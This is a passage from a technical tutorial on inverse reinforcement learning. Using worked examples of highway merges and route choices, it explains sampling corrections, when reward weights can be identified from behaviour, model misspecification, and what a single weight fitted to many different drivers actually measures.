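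Sampling can cover both manoeuvres. The analyst generates a set of candidate trajectories, for instance smooth paths into each gap at a range of speeds, and replaces the integral with a sum over the candidates. This turns the problem back into a choice from a list, so the fitted weights again depend on what the list contains, as the fourth merge showed. Suppose the sampler in the three-merge example produces the moderate merge twice and the other two once each. The moderate merge's 50% share is now split between two candidates at 25% each, which makes it look much less attractive. The fitted weight for delay drops from 1.22 to $-0.16$ and the weight for jerk from 1.43 to 0.04, although the driver's behaviour is the same.

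The cure is *importance sampling*, which divides each candidate's term in the sum by the probability $q(\tau)$ with which the sampler produces it:

$$Z(w) \approx \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau_i)}}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

The two copies of the moderate merge then count as one, and the fit recovers the original weights. The correction works badly if the sampler rarely generates the trajectories that are likely under the model, because a few candidates with tiny $q$ then dominate the sum. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method that Rawat and Rust describe, addresses this by improving the sampler during the fit. The reward in this method is a neural network. After each change in the reward, a few rounds of reinforcement learning move the sampler towards trajectories that score well under the new reward, and importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch.

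## Which weights one agent's behaviour can determine

With 100 recorded mornings, each weight in the three-merge example has a standard error of about 0.4. Recording more mornings would shrink this error, but other kinds of uncertainty would remain however many were recorded. Two sets of weights are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same behaviour. A weight is *identified* if the distribution of observed behaviour determines it uniquely, given the model's assumptions and unlimited data.

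### The scale of the weights

The choice probabilities depend on each weight divided by the noise scale $\sigma$. A driver with weights of 1.22 on delay and 1.43 on jerk and a noise scale of 1 therefore has the same merging probabilities as a driver with weights of 2.44 and 2.86 and a noise scale of 2. Observed behaviour can determine only $w/\sigma$, so analysts usually set $\sigma$ to 1 by convention.

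Ratios of weights do not have this problem, because $\sigma$ cancels. Both drivers act as if one unit of jerk were about as bad as 1.17 seconds of delay. If one feature is a toll, dividing every weight by the toll's weight expresses them all in money.

The size of a single weight is much less informative, since a larger weight can reflect either a stronger preference or less noisy choices. If fog makes gaps harder to judge, a model fitted to foggy mornings will have smaller weights even though the driver dislikes delay and jerk just as much. Rawat and Rust note, for the closely related entropy-bonus model, that choices become uniformly random as the noise scale grows, so a driver who picks merges at random may have no preferences or may have strong ones and choose very noisily.

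Some noise in the driver's choices helps the analyst. If the driver always took the best option, the analyst could learn only which option was best, and any positive reward for that option with zero for the rest would fit the data. If the driver takes the moderate merge on 50% of mornings and the late one on 30%, the analyst can also infer how far apart the two are in utility, relative to the noise.

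### Shaping

Rewards can also differ in when they arrive. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is *shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It moves utility between time steps and leaves the preferred behaviour unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof for a noisy agent. If $Q(s,a)$ solves the soft Bellman equation for the old reward, then $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ solves it for the new one. The same $\Phi(s)$ is subtracted from the value of every action in a state, so the action probabilities stay the same.

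Progress towards the destination is an obvious feature for a driving reward, but on a trip with a fixed destination it is a shaping term. If $\Phi$ is minus the remaining distance in kilometres and there is no discounting, progress in one step is $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. On a trip that starts 10 km away, progress adds up to 10 km on every route, because a driver who heads away from the destination makes negative progress and has to make it up later, so a weight of 0 on progress predicts the same routes as a weight of 100.

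The weight on progress does affect predictions if each clip stops after, say, five seconds, since some clips contain more progress than others. But the weight then partly measures what the driver expects to gain after the clip ends, which the model leaves out. Discounting also makes the weight affect predictions, because early progress then counts for more than late progress.

Adding a constant to the reward in every step does not affect behaviour if the number of steps is fixed or the process never ends. It can affect behaviour if the trip ends on arrival, because a constant of −1 per second is then a weight on delay.

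Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large this ambiguity is when the reward can be any function of state and action. They assume that the analyst knows the noise scale, the discount factor and the transition rule. Then every reward that produces a given policy has the form

$$r(s,a) = \sigma\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

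and any choice of the function $v$ works. The chosen $v$ becomes the driver's value function. A count of unknowns gives the intuition. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state.

If we set $v$ to zero everywhere, we get a driver who never looks beyond the current step and whose reward for each action is $\sigma$ times the logarithm of its probability. So without some restriction on the reward, we can't tell from behaviour in one environment whether the driver plans ahead.

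In the two-stage merge, the driver holds off 80% of the time and then takes the moderate merge with probability 0.625. All three rewards in this table produce that behaviour:

| Reward | Merge abruptly | Hold off | Moderate merge | Late merge | Predicted holding off in denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.85 | 0 | −1.94 | −2.45 | 89% |
| Short-sighted ($v=0$) | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.47 | −0.98 | 80% |
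| Holding off and late merge set to 0 | −0.41 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 71% |

The last column is a forecast for denser traffic, in which half of all abrupt merges fail after the lurch and leave the driver facing the later choice. Under the original reward, attempting an abrupt merge is now worth $-2.85 + \tfrac12(-1.47) \approx -3.59$, compared with −1.47 for holding off, so the driver holds off 89% of the time. The short-sighted driver attaches no value to the later choice and still holds off 80% of the time, so the rewards were equivalent only for the old traffic.

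### Features that move together

A weighted sum of a few features has far fewer parameters than a table with an entry for every state and action, so it cannot express most shaping terms. But an analyst can still choose features whose individual weights cannot be determined from behaviour.

If the moderate merge instead had 1 second of delay and 1 unit of jerk, the three merges would have (delay, jerk) of (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and delay plus jerk would be 2 in every case. The features would then be *collinear*, meaning that either one could be calculated from the other. Adding a constant $c$ to both weights would lower the utility of every merge by $2c$ and leave the probabilities unchanged.

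Suppose that in every seven mornings the driver merges abruptly once, moderately twice and late four times. Each step towards a later merge adds one second of delay, removes one unit of jerk and doubles the share, so the weight on jerk exceeds the weight on delay by $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The choices identify only this difference. A driver with weights of 1 on delay and 1.69 on jerk dislikes both, a driver with 0 and 0.69 doesn't mind delay, and a driver with −1 and −0.31 enjoys both, yet all three make each kind of merge in the same proportions. The problem of scale left the ratio of the weights identifiable, but here neither the ratio nor the signs can be identified.

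### The curvature test

For rewards that are weighted sums, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cover shaping and collinearity with a single test. The test uses the loss that the min-max fit minimises. A direction in weight space, meaning a fixed proportion in which to change the weights, has no effect on behaviour exactly when the loss is flat along it. If $\xi$ is the direction and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the curvature is

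$$\xi^\top H\,\xi = \frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_\xi(s_t,a_t)^2\Big].$$

Here $A_\xi(s,a)$ is the change in the expected total of the feature combination $\xi\cdot f$ when the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of choosing with the usual probabilities. The squares add up to zero only if no available action ever changes this expected total.

The condition is simpler when each action has only one possible result. The loss is then flat along $\xi$ if $\xi\cdot f$ has the same total on every available trajectory from the same starting point. Progress on a trip to a fixed destination meets this condition because it totals 10 km on every route. Delay plus jerk in the collinear example also meets it.

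Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the flat directions are the same at every set of weights. An analyst who has a model of the road can therefore run the test before recording any drivers, by setting all weights to zero, which simulates a driver who acts at random. The test treats $\sigma$ as known, so it does not detect the ambiguity of scale.

A nearly flat direction also makes the weights hard to estimate. With the original moderate merge, which has 0.5 units of jerk, the curvature is about 0.96 when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, but only 0.03 when both rise together. The sum of delay and jerk is 2 for two of the merges and 1.5 for the moderate one, and only this small difference lets the analyst estimate the overall level of the weights. If the moderate merge had 0.9 units of jerk and the driver still chose the merges in the same proportions, the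 analyst would need about 2,500 mornings, instead of 100, for a standard error of 0.4.

The curvature also enters the error rate. If transitions are certain, the model is correct and the $K$ weights are identified, then with many trajectories

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w-w)^\top H\,(\hat w-w)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma K}{n},$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimate and $n$ the number of trajectories. For two weights and 100 mornings this is 0.02. Halving the typical error takes four times as many recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no other estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the deterministic case. Under random transitions, the error of the min-max weights still falls as $1/n$, but from a level that may be higher.

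### Fixing the reward of one action

Econometricians often remove the ambiguity of shaping by assuming that they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published this result in 2002, and Kang presents it with the anchor's reward set to zero. In Kang's example, a company decides when to replace its bus engines. Replacement is the anchor, on the assumption that the analyst knows what a new engine costs. For a driver, the anchor might be holding speed.

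The derivation has three steps, with $\sigma$ set to 1. First, the logarithm of the odds between any action and the anchor gives the difference between their $Q$ values. Second, because the anchor $a_0$ has a reward of zero, the soft Bellman equation for it contains only the value function:

$$V(s) = -\log\pi(a_0\mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s').$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, which depends only on the observed probabilities and the transition rule. Third, the values give $Q$ for every action, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q$ leaves the reward.

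Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because some reward with a zero in the right places will fit any behaviour. But the choice of anchor can still make forecasts for new conditions wrong. The last row of the table above shows the result of setting the rewards of holding off and of the late merge to zero. The resulting model fits the old behaviour perfectly, but it predicts that the driver will hold off 71% of the time in denser traffic, when the right answer is 89%. The late merge really has a utility of −2.45, so setting it to zero distorts the other rewards. An anchor is safe if its reward is known, or if the analyst only wants forecasts that don't depend on the anchor.

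### Observing the driver under different conditions

Observing the same preferences in another environment is a more informative remedy. In the two-stage merge, an analyst could return to the ramp once traffic had become denser and see whether the driver held off 71%, 80% or 89% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents that share a reward but have different transition rules or discount factors. Each agent's policy determines the reward except for one free number per state, so the two policies leave $2n$ unknowns. The two resulting rewards must be equal for each of the $nk$ combinations of state and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

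Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

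The rank is the number of independent equations for the $2n$ unknown values. The required rank is $2n - 1$, because the reward can be determined only up to an additive constant. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 cells from two experts whose moves failed to go as intended with different probabilities.

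If the two agents differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler. The expected value of every non-constant function of the next state must depend on the action. In other words, the agents must be able to influence everything about the state that could matter to them.

These theorems assume that the policies and transitions are known exactly. Two environments that barely differ may satisfy the rank condition and still be useless in practice, because small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. Estimation error can also make a matrix appear to have full rank when the true one does not. Rolland and colleagues guard against this with a test based on singular values, which measure how close a matrix is to losing rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix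 in the rank condition has to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor.

The theorems also assume that the reward stays the same across environments. When the data come from two drivers, this means assuming that both have the same weights, which is often doubtful. The assumption is more plausible for one driver observed before and after a change to the ramp, as long as the driver has had time to learn how the new ramp works and has not changed in other ways.

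### Deadlines and rewards that ignore the action

A deadline can let an analyst identify a driver's reward without observing a second environment. In the last step before the deadline, the driver has no later decisions to consider, so an analyst who knows how much each final state is worth can infer differences in immediate reward from the driver's choices. Choices in earlier steps also depend on future rewards. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that comparing behaviour at different times can identify a reward that stays the same from step to step. The driver must be able to reach every state after the same number of steps, and the possible sequences of actions must differ enough in how long they spend in each state. Identification fails if the states form two groups that the driver visits in strict alternation, because the analyst can add $c$ to the reward in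 one group and subtract $c/\gamma$ in the other without changing any choice.

Another approach restricts the reward to depend on the state alone. *Adversarial IRL*, a method from Fu, Luo and Levine, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning program. The classifier includes a shaping term meant to absorb everything except the true reward. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, perfect training recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which an analyst could have estimated by counting. These can be turned into a reward only if the reward does not depend on the action, the transitions are deterministic, and the states are well enough connected. In driving, the first condition rules out a direct penalty for harsh braking, unless the state includes the car's recent acceleration.

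### Variables the driver cannot influence

Observing behaviour in more environments cannot remove all ambiguity about the reward. A variable is *exogenous* if the agent's actions don't affect it, like the weather or, for a single driver, the price of fuel. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

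Suppose two drivers are alike except that one hates rain and the other doesn't mind it. Rain lowers the first driver's utility by the same amount whether the car merges now or later, so it has no effect on the merge, and observing both drivers in a wetter city would not help tell them apart.

This negative result concerns unrestricted rewards, which can assign a separate number to every combination of state and action. It may not apply when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. A plain "rain" feature still has no effect on behaviour, but the analyst can leave it out and include "closeness on a wet road", which the driver controls.

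Rolland and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a standard 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Two firms with different volatility give a matrix of rank 552, but identifying an unrestricted reward requires a rank of 799. When the reward must be a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the matrix for the restricted problem has full rank, 803, and they recover the three weights exactly, with no free constant. The extra information comes from assuming that the reward depends only on these three features, so the result is reliable only if the feature list is correct.

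### Predictions that survive

Partly identified weights can still give a safe forecast if every set of weights that fits the data gives the same one. In the collinear example, the weight on jerk exceeds the weight on delay by 0.69, but their level is unknown. Suppose the road authority opens a fourth merge with 1.5 seconds of delay and 0.5 units of jerk. Its features also sum to 2, so every set of weights that fits the data predicts the same share for it, 29%. The effect of closing one of the old merges can also be forecast, because the odds between the remaining two stay the same.

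The predicted share for a fourth merge, with 1 second of delay and 0.5 units of jerk, depends on the weights. With weights of 0 and 0.69, the driver would choose it on 29% of mornings, and with weights of 1 and 1.69, on 40%. The analyst can report a range instead of a single share. If the driver doesn't enjoy delay, the share is at least 29%, but it has no upper limit below 100%, because higher weights increasingly favour a merge with less of both features.

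For linear rewards, a forecast for a new road is safe when every change of weights that had no effect on the old road also has none on the new one. Rolland and colleagues prove the equivalent condition for unrestricted rewards, that a forecast for a new environment is safe exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a grid in which a random wind pushes it off course. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is never fully identified. But after four experts in different wind conditions, further experts added no information about the reward, and a reward fitted to the four produced the right policy under winds that none of them had faced. In the investment model, a reward fitted to firms with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 also predicted behaviour correctly at 0.6, despite the missing rank.

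Questions about the preferences themselves are harder to answer. If delay and jerk are collinear in the existing merges, the number of seconds the driver would give up to avoid a unit of jerk doesn't affect any forecast about those merges, so it can't be inferred from them. An engineer would need that number to decide whether to smooth the ramp if doing so made the wait longer.

### When the model of the driver is wrong

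All of these results assume that the analyst has the right model of how the driver turns preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this will never be quite true of people. The standard IRL models assume that people act optimally, apart from some noise. But people often discount hyperbolically, which makes them more impatient about short delays than about long ones, and many are sensitive to risk.

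The formula from Cao and colleagues shows where such errors go. Suppose that the driver discounts at $\gamma_D$ and believes in transition probabilities $P_D$, while the analyst assumes $\gamma_A$ and $P_A$. With an unrestricted reward the analyst can still fit the behaviour perfectly. Apart from shaping, the inferred reward is

$$r_A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma_D\,\mathbb{E}_{P_D}[V(s')] - \gamma_A\,\mathbb{E}_{P_A}[V(s')],$$

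where $V$ is the driver's own value function. The last two terms cancel if the analyst is right about the driver's patience and beliefs. Otherwise the difference becomes part of the inferred reward. A driver who overestimates how often gaps close will seem to dislike merging for its own sake.

A model can fit the data well and still contain this error. Suppose that the driver in the original three-merge example feels every second of delay as a second and a half. The fitted weight on delay, 1.22, is then the true weight of 0.82 multiplied by 1.5. The analyst concludes that the driver would accept 1.17 seconds of delay to avoid a unit of jerk, but the true figure is about 1.75 seconds. If the road authority puts up a display with accurate waiting times, and the driver believes it, late merges will rise from 30% of mornings to 42%, whereas the analyst's model predicts no change.

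That experiment would also expose the mistake, as long as the display changes the driver's beliefs but not what the driver wants. Merging data alone could not expose the mistake.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that an algorithm cannot learn both a person's preferences and their typical mistakes without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes.

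Their argument starts from the premise that a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions, jointly produce behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy. This is hard to dispute as a description of IRL, though the observer may have other evidence, such as what the driver says. A driver who complains about the lurch of an abrupt merge has given a good reason to put a weight on jerk. But to use the complaint, the analyst has to assume something about how people's words relate to their preferences, just as using behaviour requires an assumption about how their actions do.

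The next premise is that the planner could be anything, since people make mistakes of many kinds. It follows that any reward is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into exactly these actions. Most researchers would reply that decades of psychological research on human error rule out some planners, such as one that makes drivers do the opposite of what they want. They would be right, but they would also be accepting Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, because the knowledge that rules out the strange planners doesn't come from the driver's behaviour.

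Their last premise is that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward that fits the behaviour need not give the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann point to three degenerate combinations that fit just as well. In one, the driver is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what the driver does. In another, the driver is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite. In the third, the driver wants nothing and just acts this way. Each takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. The true combination also generates the behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter, and it may well be longer because it also specifies which actions were mistakes. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as an impossibility theorem for learners that favour the joint simplicity of planner and reward.

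The short feature lists in driving models rule out some degenerate explanations of a driver's behaviour. A reward for "whatever this driver does" is generally not a weighted sum of delay and jerk, so the lists exclude a perfectly rational driver with that reward. They don't exclude an anti-rational driver, such as one who dislikes smooth merges but tends to make them anyway. Behaviour depends only on $w/\sigma$, so reversing the sign of every weight and of the noise scale $\sigma$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual rule that $\sigma$ is positive excludes the anti-rational driver by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer, which few would dispute.

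Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore rules out learning preferences with no assumptions about rationality. It leaves open whether roughly correct assumptions give roughly correct weights, and Skalse and Abate investigate that question. They derive exact conditions on how far behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred reward is wrong, for three standard models: perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy, and the one-choice-at-a-time model that Bayesian IRL uses.

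Skalse and Abate also review earlier evidence, which is mixed. Chan and colleagues (2021) ran IRL with a range of planners from the psychology literature. A wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumed planner came closer to the real one. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and had serious practical difficulties. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied mistakes about the choice set, the options the analyst thinks the person had, and found that some of them are catastrophic for the inferred reward. Such mistakes are easy to make on a road, where a camera may record a gap that a driver behind a truck never saw.

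## What a single set of weights means when agents differ

So far the trajectories have come from one driver. Traffic data usually cover thousands of drivers with a few trips each, so a common approach is a *pooled fit*, which estimates one set of weights from everybody's behaviour. This assumes that all drivers have the same weights, which is almost certainly false, so we need to know what the fitted weights measure when drivers differ.

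### The target of a pooled fit

Suppose that each driver follows the exponential formula with weights of their own. Averaging over drivers gives the population's distribution over trajectories, $\bar P(\tau)$. In general no single set of weights reproduces $\bar P$, but maximum likelihood still returns an answer. With unlimited data, the answer is the set of weights whose predictions lie closest to $\bar P$:

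$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_\tau \bar P(\tau)\,\log\frac{\bar P(\tau)}{P_w(\tau)}.$$

The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lecture notes from Stanford show that the average log-likelihood equals a constant minus this divergence, so raising one lowers the other.

Statisticians call $w^*$ the *pseudo-true* value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the value the fitting procedure actually targets when the model is wrong. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) warns that if the true and pseudo-true values differ, it is not obvious that the pseudo-true value has any bearing on the analyst's original question.

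Even when drivers differ, the slope of the log-likelihood is still the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. The slope is zero at the best fit, so a single set of weights fitted to all the drivers reproduces the population's average feature totals no matter how much they differ. A good match on those totals is not evidence that the drivers are alike.

### Half the drivers at 1 and half at 3

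Take two routes to the same destination, one of which saves $t$ minutes. With a weight of $w$ on each minute saved and a noise scale of 1, a driver takes the faster route with probability

$$P(\text{fast}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wt}}.$$

Half the drivers have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3. When the faster route saves one minute, 73.1% of the first group and 95.3% of the second take it, or 84.2% overall. The logarithm of the overall odds, and so the pooled weight, is 1.67. When the route saves two minutes, the shares are 88.1% and 99.8%, or 93.9% overall. The log-odds are now 2.74, and dividing by two minutes gives a pooled weight of 1.37.

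| Minutes saved | Share on the faster route | Pooled weight per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.0% | 1.89 |
| 1 | 84.2% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 93.9% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 1.14 |

The drivers are the same in every row, with a mean weight of 2, but the pooled weight approaches 2 only when the time difference is tiny. As the difference grows, almost all drivers with a weight of 3 take the faster route. Nearly everyone left on the slower route then has a weight of 1, so the odds increasingly reflect that group. Estimates from long detours would therefore make drivers appear to care less about a minute than estimates from short detours, even if both were based on the same people.

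An analyst who has seen only one-minute differences would use a weight of 1.67 to forecast that 96.6% of drivers take a route that saves two minutes. The correct share is 93.9%, so the model predicts only a little over half of the traffic that stays on the slower route.

If the data contain only one time difference, the analyst cannot tell that the drivers differ, because identical drivers with a weight of 1.67 would produce the same 84.2%. Data on both differences show a misfit. If the two differences are equally common, the pooled weight is 1.49, which predicts 81.6% at one minute (too low) and 95.2% at two (too high). The fit matches the average number of minutes saved, so the two errors offset each other in that average.

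This misfit doesn't prove that the drivers differ, because identical drivers who value the first minute saved at 1.67 and the second at 1.06 would produce both shares exactly. To tell a mixed population from diminishing returns, the analyst needs repeated trips by the same people. At a one-minute difference, 72.1% of the mixed drivers would take the faster route on both of two trips, compared with 70.9% of identical ones. With two trips per driver, the analyst needs roughly 500 drivers for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

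### Tastes that cancel or get in each other's way

The differences are much larger when tastes are opposed. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, give an example with two equally common types of people. One type chooses option A over option B 90% of the time, and the other does so only 10% of the time. If A is a freeway and B a coast road, the two types have weights of about +2.2 and −2.2 on the freeway. Half of all trips use the freeway, so the pooled weight is zero.

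Zero is also the mean weight, and it gives the right forecast for one trip by a driver we know nothing about. But a weight of zero would mean that drivers don't mind which road they take, and nearly all of them do. Drivers repeat their choice on a second trip 82% of the time, while the pooled model predicts 50%.

The pooled model also fails if a second, equally good freeway opens. It predicts that each of the three roads will get a third of the traffic, so 67% of trips will use a freeway. If the random part of utility is independent across the three roads, the true share is only 56%, because the new freeway takes most of its traffic from the old one and few coast-road drivers want either.

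Pooling drivers can distort a weight they all share if they differ in something else. Suppose that all drivers put a weight of 1 on each minute saved, but half have a liking for the freeway worth 2 units of utility and the other half have an equal dislike of it. When the two roads take the same time, 50% of drivers use the freeway. When the freeway is a minute faster, 95.3% of those who like it and 26.9% of those who don't use it, or 61.1% overall. The log-odds of using the freeway rise from 0 to 0.45, so a pooled fit estimates the weight of a minute as 0.45, less than half of every driver's actual weight.

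*Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008) proves that if a change multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but people start from different odds, the factor calculated from their average probabilities is always closer to 1 than that shared factor.

### Taste or noise

The drivers with weights of 1 and 3 may not differ in taste. Behaviour determines only $w/\sigma$, so they could all have a weight of 3 on a minute, with a noise scale of 3 in the first group and 1 in the second. Drivers in the noisier group look as if they care less about everything. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that the weights on factors in the model come out small if factors outside it largely decide what a person does. This is likely for a driver who often runs errands on the way home.

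With a toll added, we can see that the two groups still trade money for time at the same rate. If the less noisy drivers have fitted weights of 3 per minute saved and −6 per dollar of toll, and the noisier drivers have weights of 1 and −2, both groups would pay up to 50 cents to save a minute.

For a single driver, taking the ratio of two weights removed the problem of scale, but a pooled fit may not recover that ratio even when everybody shares it. Suppose every driver values a minute at 50 cents, and the data cover two routes, a free one that saves one minute and one that saves three minutes for a 50-cent toll. Overall, 84.2% of drivers take the first route when it is offered, and 93.9% take the second. The pooled weights that fit these shares are 1.67 per minute and −4.56 per dollar, which imply that a minute is worth only 37 cents.

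Discrete choice researchers have long argued over whether data can separate differences in noise scale from differences in taste. They usually start from a random-coefficients model, which draws each person's weights from an estimated distribution. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (Greene and Hensher, 2010) multiplies those weights by a random scale and interprets the results as separate estimates of differences in scale and in taste.

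Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that differences in scale cannot be separated from differences in taste when utility is linear in the weights. Each person's choices depend on the product of scale and taste, so even unlimited data can reveal only how that product varies across people. Many combinations of scale and taste can produce the same distribution of products.

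In a Danish survey, 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. Fitting one set of weights and one noise scale to everyone gave a value of 37.91 kroner for an hour of travel time. Letting only the noise scale vary between people improved the log-likelihood by 1,121 units with one extra parameter, and the value of an hour fell to 8.65 kroner. Because only the scale could vary in that model, it would also have absorbed any differences in taste, so the better fit doesn't show that people differ mainly in noise.

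Hess and Rose then compared two richer models with *lognormal* distributions (the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve). One let the tastes for time and money be correlated across people, without a separate scale. The other multiplied uncorrelated tastes by a random scale. Their log-likelihoods were −9,326.70 and −9,326.45, a difference that Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. A product of lognormals is itself lognormal, so the two models are equivalent. When the tastes followed a normal distribution instead, adding a random scale improved the fit by about 300 units. Hess and Rose attribute this to the more flexible shape produced by multiplying two distributions.

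I find no good answer to this argument in the linear case. Hess and Train extend it to models that sort people into groups. In their example, shoppers who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also respond strongly to cheap loans, while some who dislike borrowing want only the rebate. Differences in noise scale also add a positive correlation between the two weights. An estimated correlation of 0.3 is the net result of all three effects, which can't be separated using the observed choices.

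Drivers' choices show whether their trade-offs differ. If only the noise scale varied, the estimated weights would differ between drivers only by a common factor, and all drivers would pay the same amount to save a minute. If those amounts differ, the drivers have different tastes, provided that their beliefs and available options are the same.

To go further, the analyst needs information beyond the observed choices. Hess and Rose suggest tying the noise scale to something measurable, or to another source such as survey answers that show how carefully a person responded. For drivers, visibility might be a suitable measure, but if their tastes also change in fog, the estimated scale would include that change.

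Differences in the shape of the noise can cause a similar problem. In simulations, *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) found that a random-coefficients model can report differences in taste among people whose tastes are identical, especially when they have many options.

### Beliefs, constraints and choice sets

Drivers can also differ in what they believe about the routes, in what they are able to do, and in their choice set, here the routes they think of. Compare a reference driver, who has weights of 3 per minute and −6 per dollar, with another who takes the faster route less often. Six explanations for the second driver give these shares:

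| Second driver | Saves 1 min | Saves 2 min | Saves 2 min, 50-cent toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a third as much about time | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| Thinks the route saves a third of the time it does | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| Cares a third as much about time and money | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Has three times the noise scale | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Cannot take the route on 23% of mornings | 73% | 77% | 73% |
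| Doesn't think of the route on 23% of mornings | 73% | 77% | 73% |

If we observe only one time difference, all six drivers look the same. Varying the time and the toll sorts them into three pairs, but no further variation in either will split a pair. Other evidence might separate the drivers within a pair. An accurate display of travel times would change the behaviour of the driver with the wrong belief, but not the one who cares less about time. A sign advertising the route would help a driver who forgets it, but not one who has to drop a child at a school on the other road.

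Tran and colleagues list six possible reasons for a detour around a toll: sensitivity to price, a school deadline, no access to a vehicle, poor information, congestion caused by others, and a gap in the GPS record. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit all six, even the GPS gap, which isn't behaviour.

Evidence from car insurance suggests that choice sets deserve more attention. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) studied which deductible households chose, meaning the part of a claim they pay themselves. They assumed only that each household considered at least some minimum number of the options. If a driver considers at least two of three routes, for example, the chosen route must be the driver's best or second-best. This rules out some preferences but doesn't identify them exactly. For more than three in four households, only a restricted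 choice set could explain the choice. Once the model allowed for this, low risk aversion could explain the data, whereas some earlier studies had reported implausibly high risk aversion.

### Why results on several agents do not help

Observing several agents in different environments can identify a reward, as described in the previous section, but Rolland and colleagues assume throughout that the agents share it. If two agents instead have separate rewards, each reward still has one free number per state, as if the analyst had studied each agent alone.

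If an analyst imposes a common reward on two drivers with different tastes, the equations may contradict each other. A contradiction would show that an assumption is wrong, but not whether it is the common reward, the model of the drivers' noise or the model of the traffic. Worse, the difference in tastes may look like an effect of the different traffic each driver faced. The equations then have a solution, and the analyst gets a reward that belongs to neither driver.

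### When pooling is the better choice

One set of weights is still often the sensible thing to estimate, because fitting each driver separately needs far more data than most records contain. Suppose each driver in the two-group example makes ten trips with a one-minute difference. The standard error of a driver's estimated weight is roughly 0.7 if the true weight is 1 and 1.5 if it is 3. In the second group, 62% of drivers take the faster route all ten times, so no finite weight fits their choices best.

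Pooling 100 such drivers gives 1.67 with a standard error of about 0.12. Treating the 1,000 trips as independent would give 0.09, which is too small because trips by the same driver resemble each other. The pooled weight is off by 0.67 for one group and 1.33 for the other, so with ten trips per driver it is slightly closer to a typical driver's weight than that driver's own estimate is. With 40 trips per driver, the individual standard errors are half as large, and separate fits are usually better.

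Pooling also predicts well how the same population will behave under similar conditions. The weight of 1.67 predicts the 84.2% share exactly, and a road authority may need nothing else to forecast next month's traffic.

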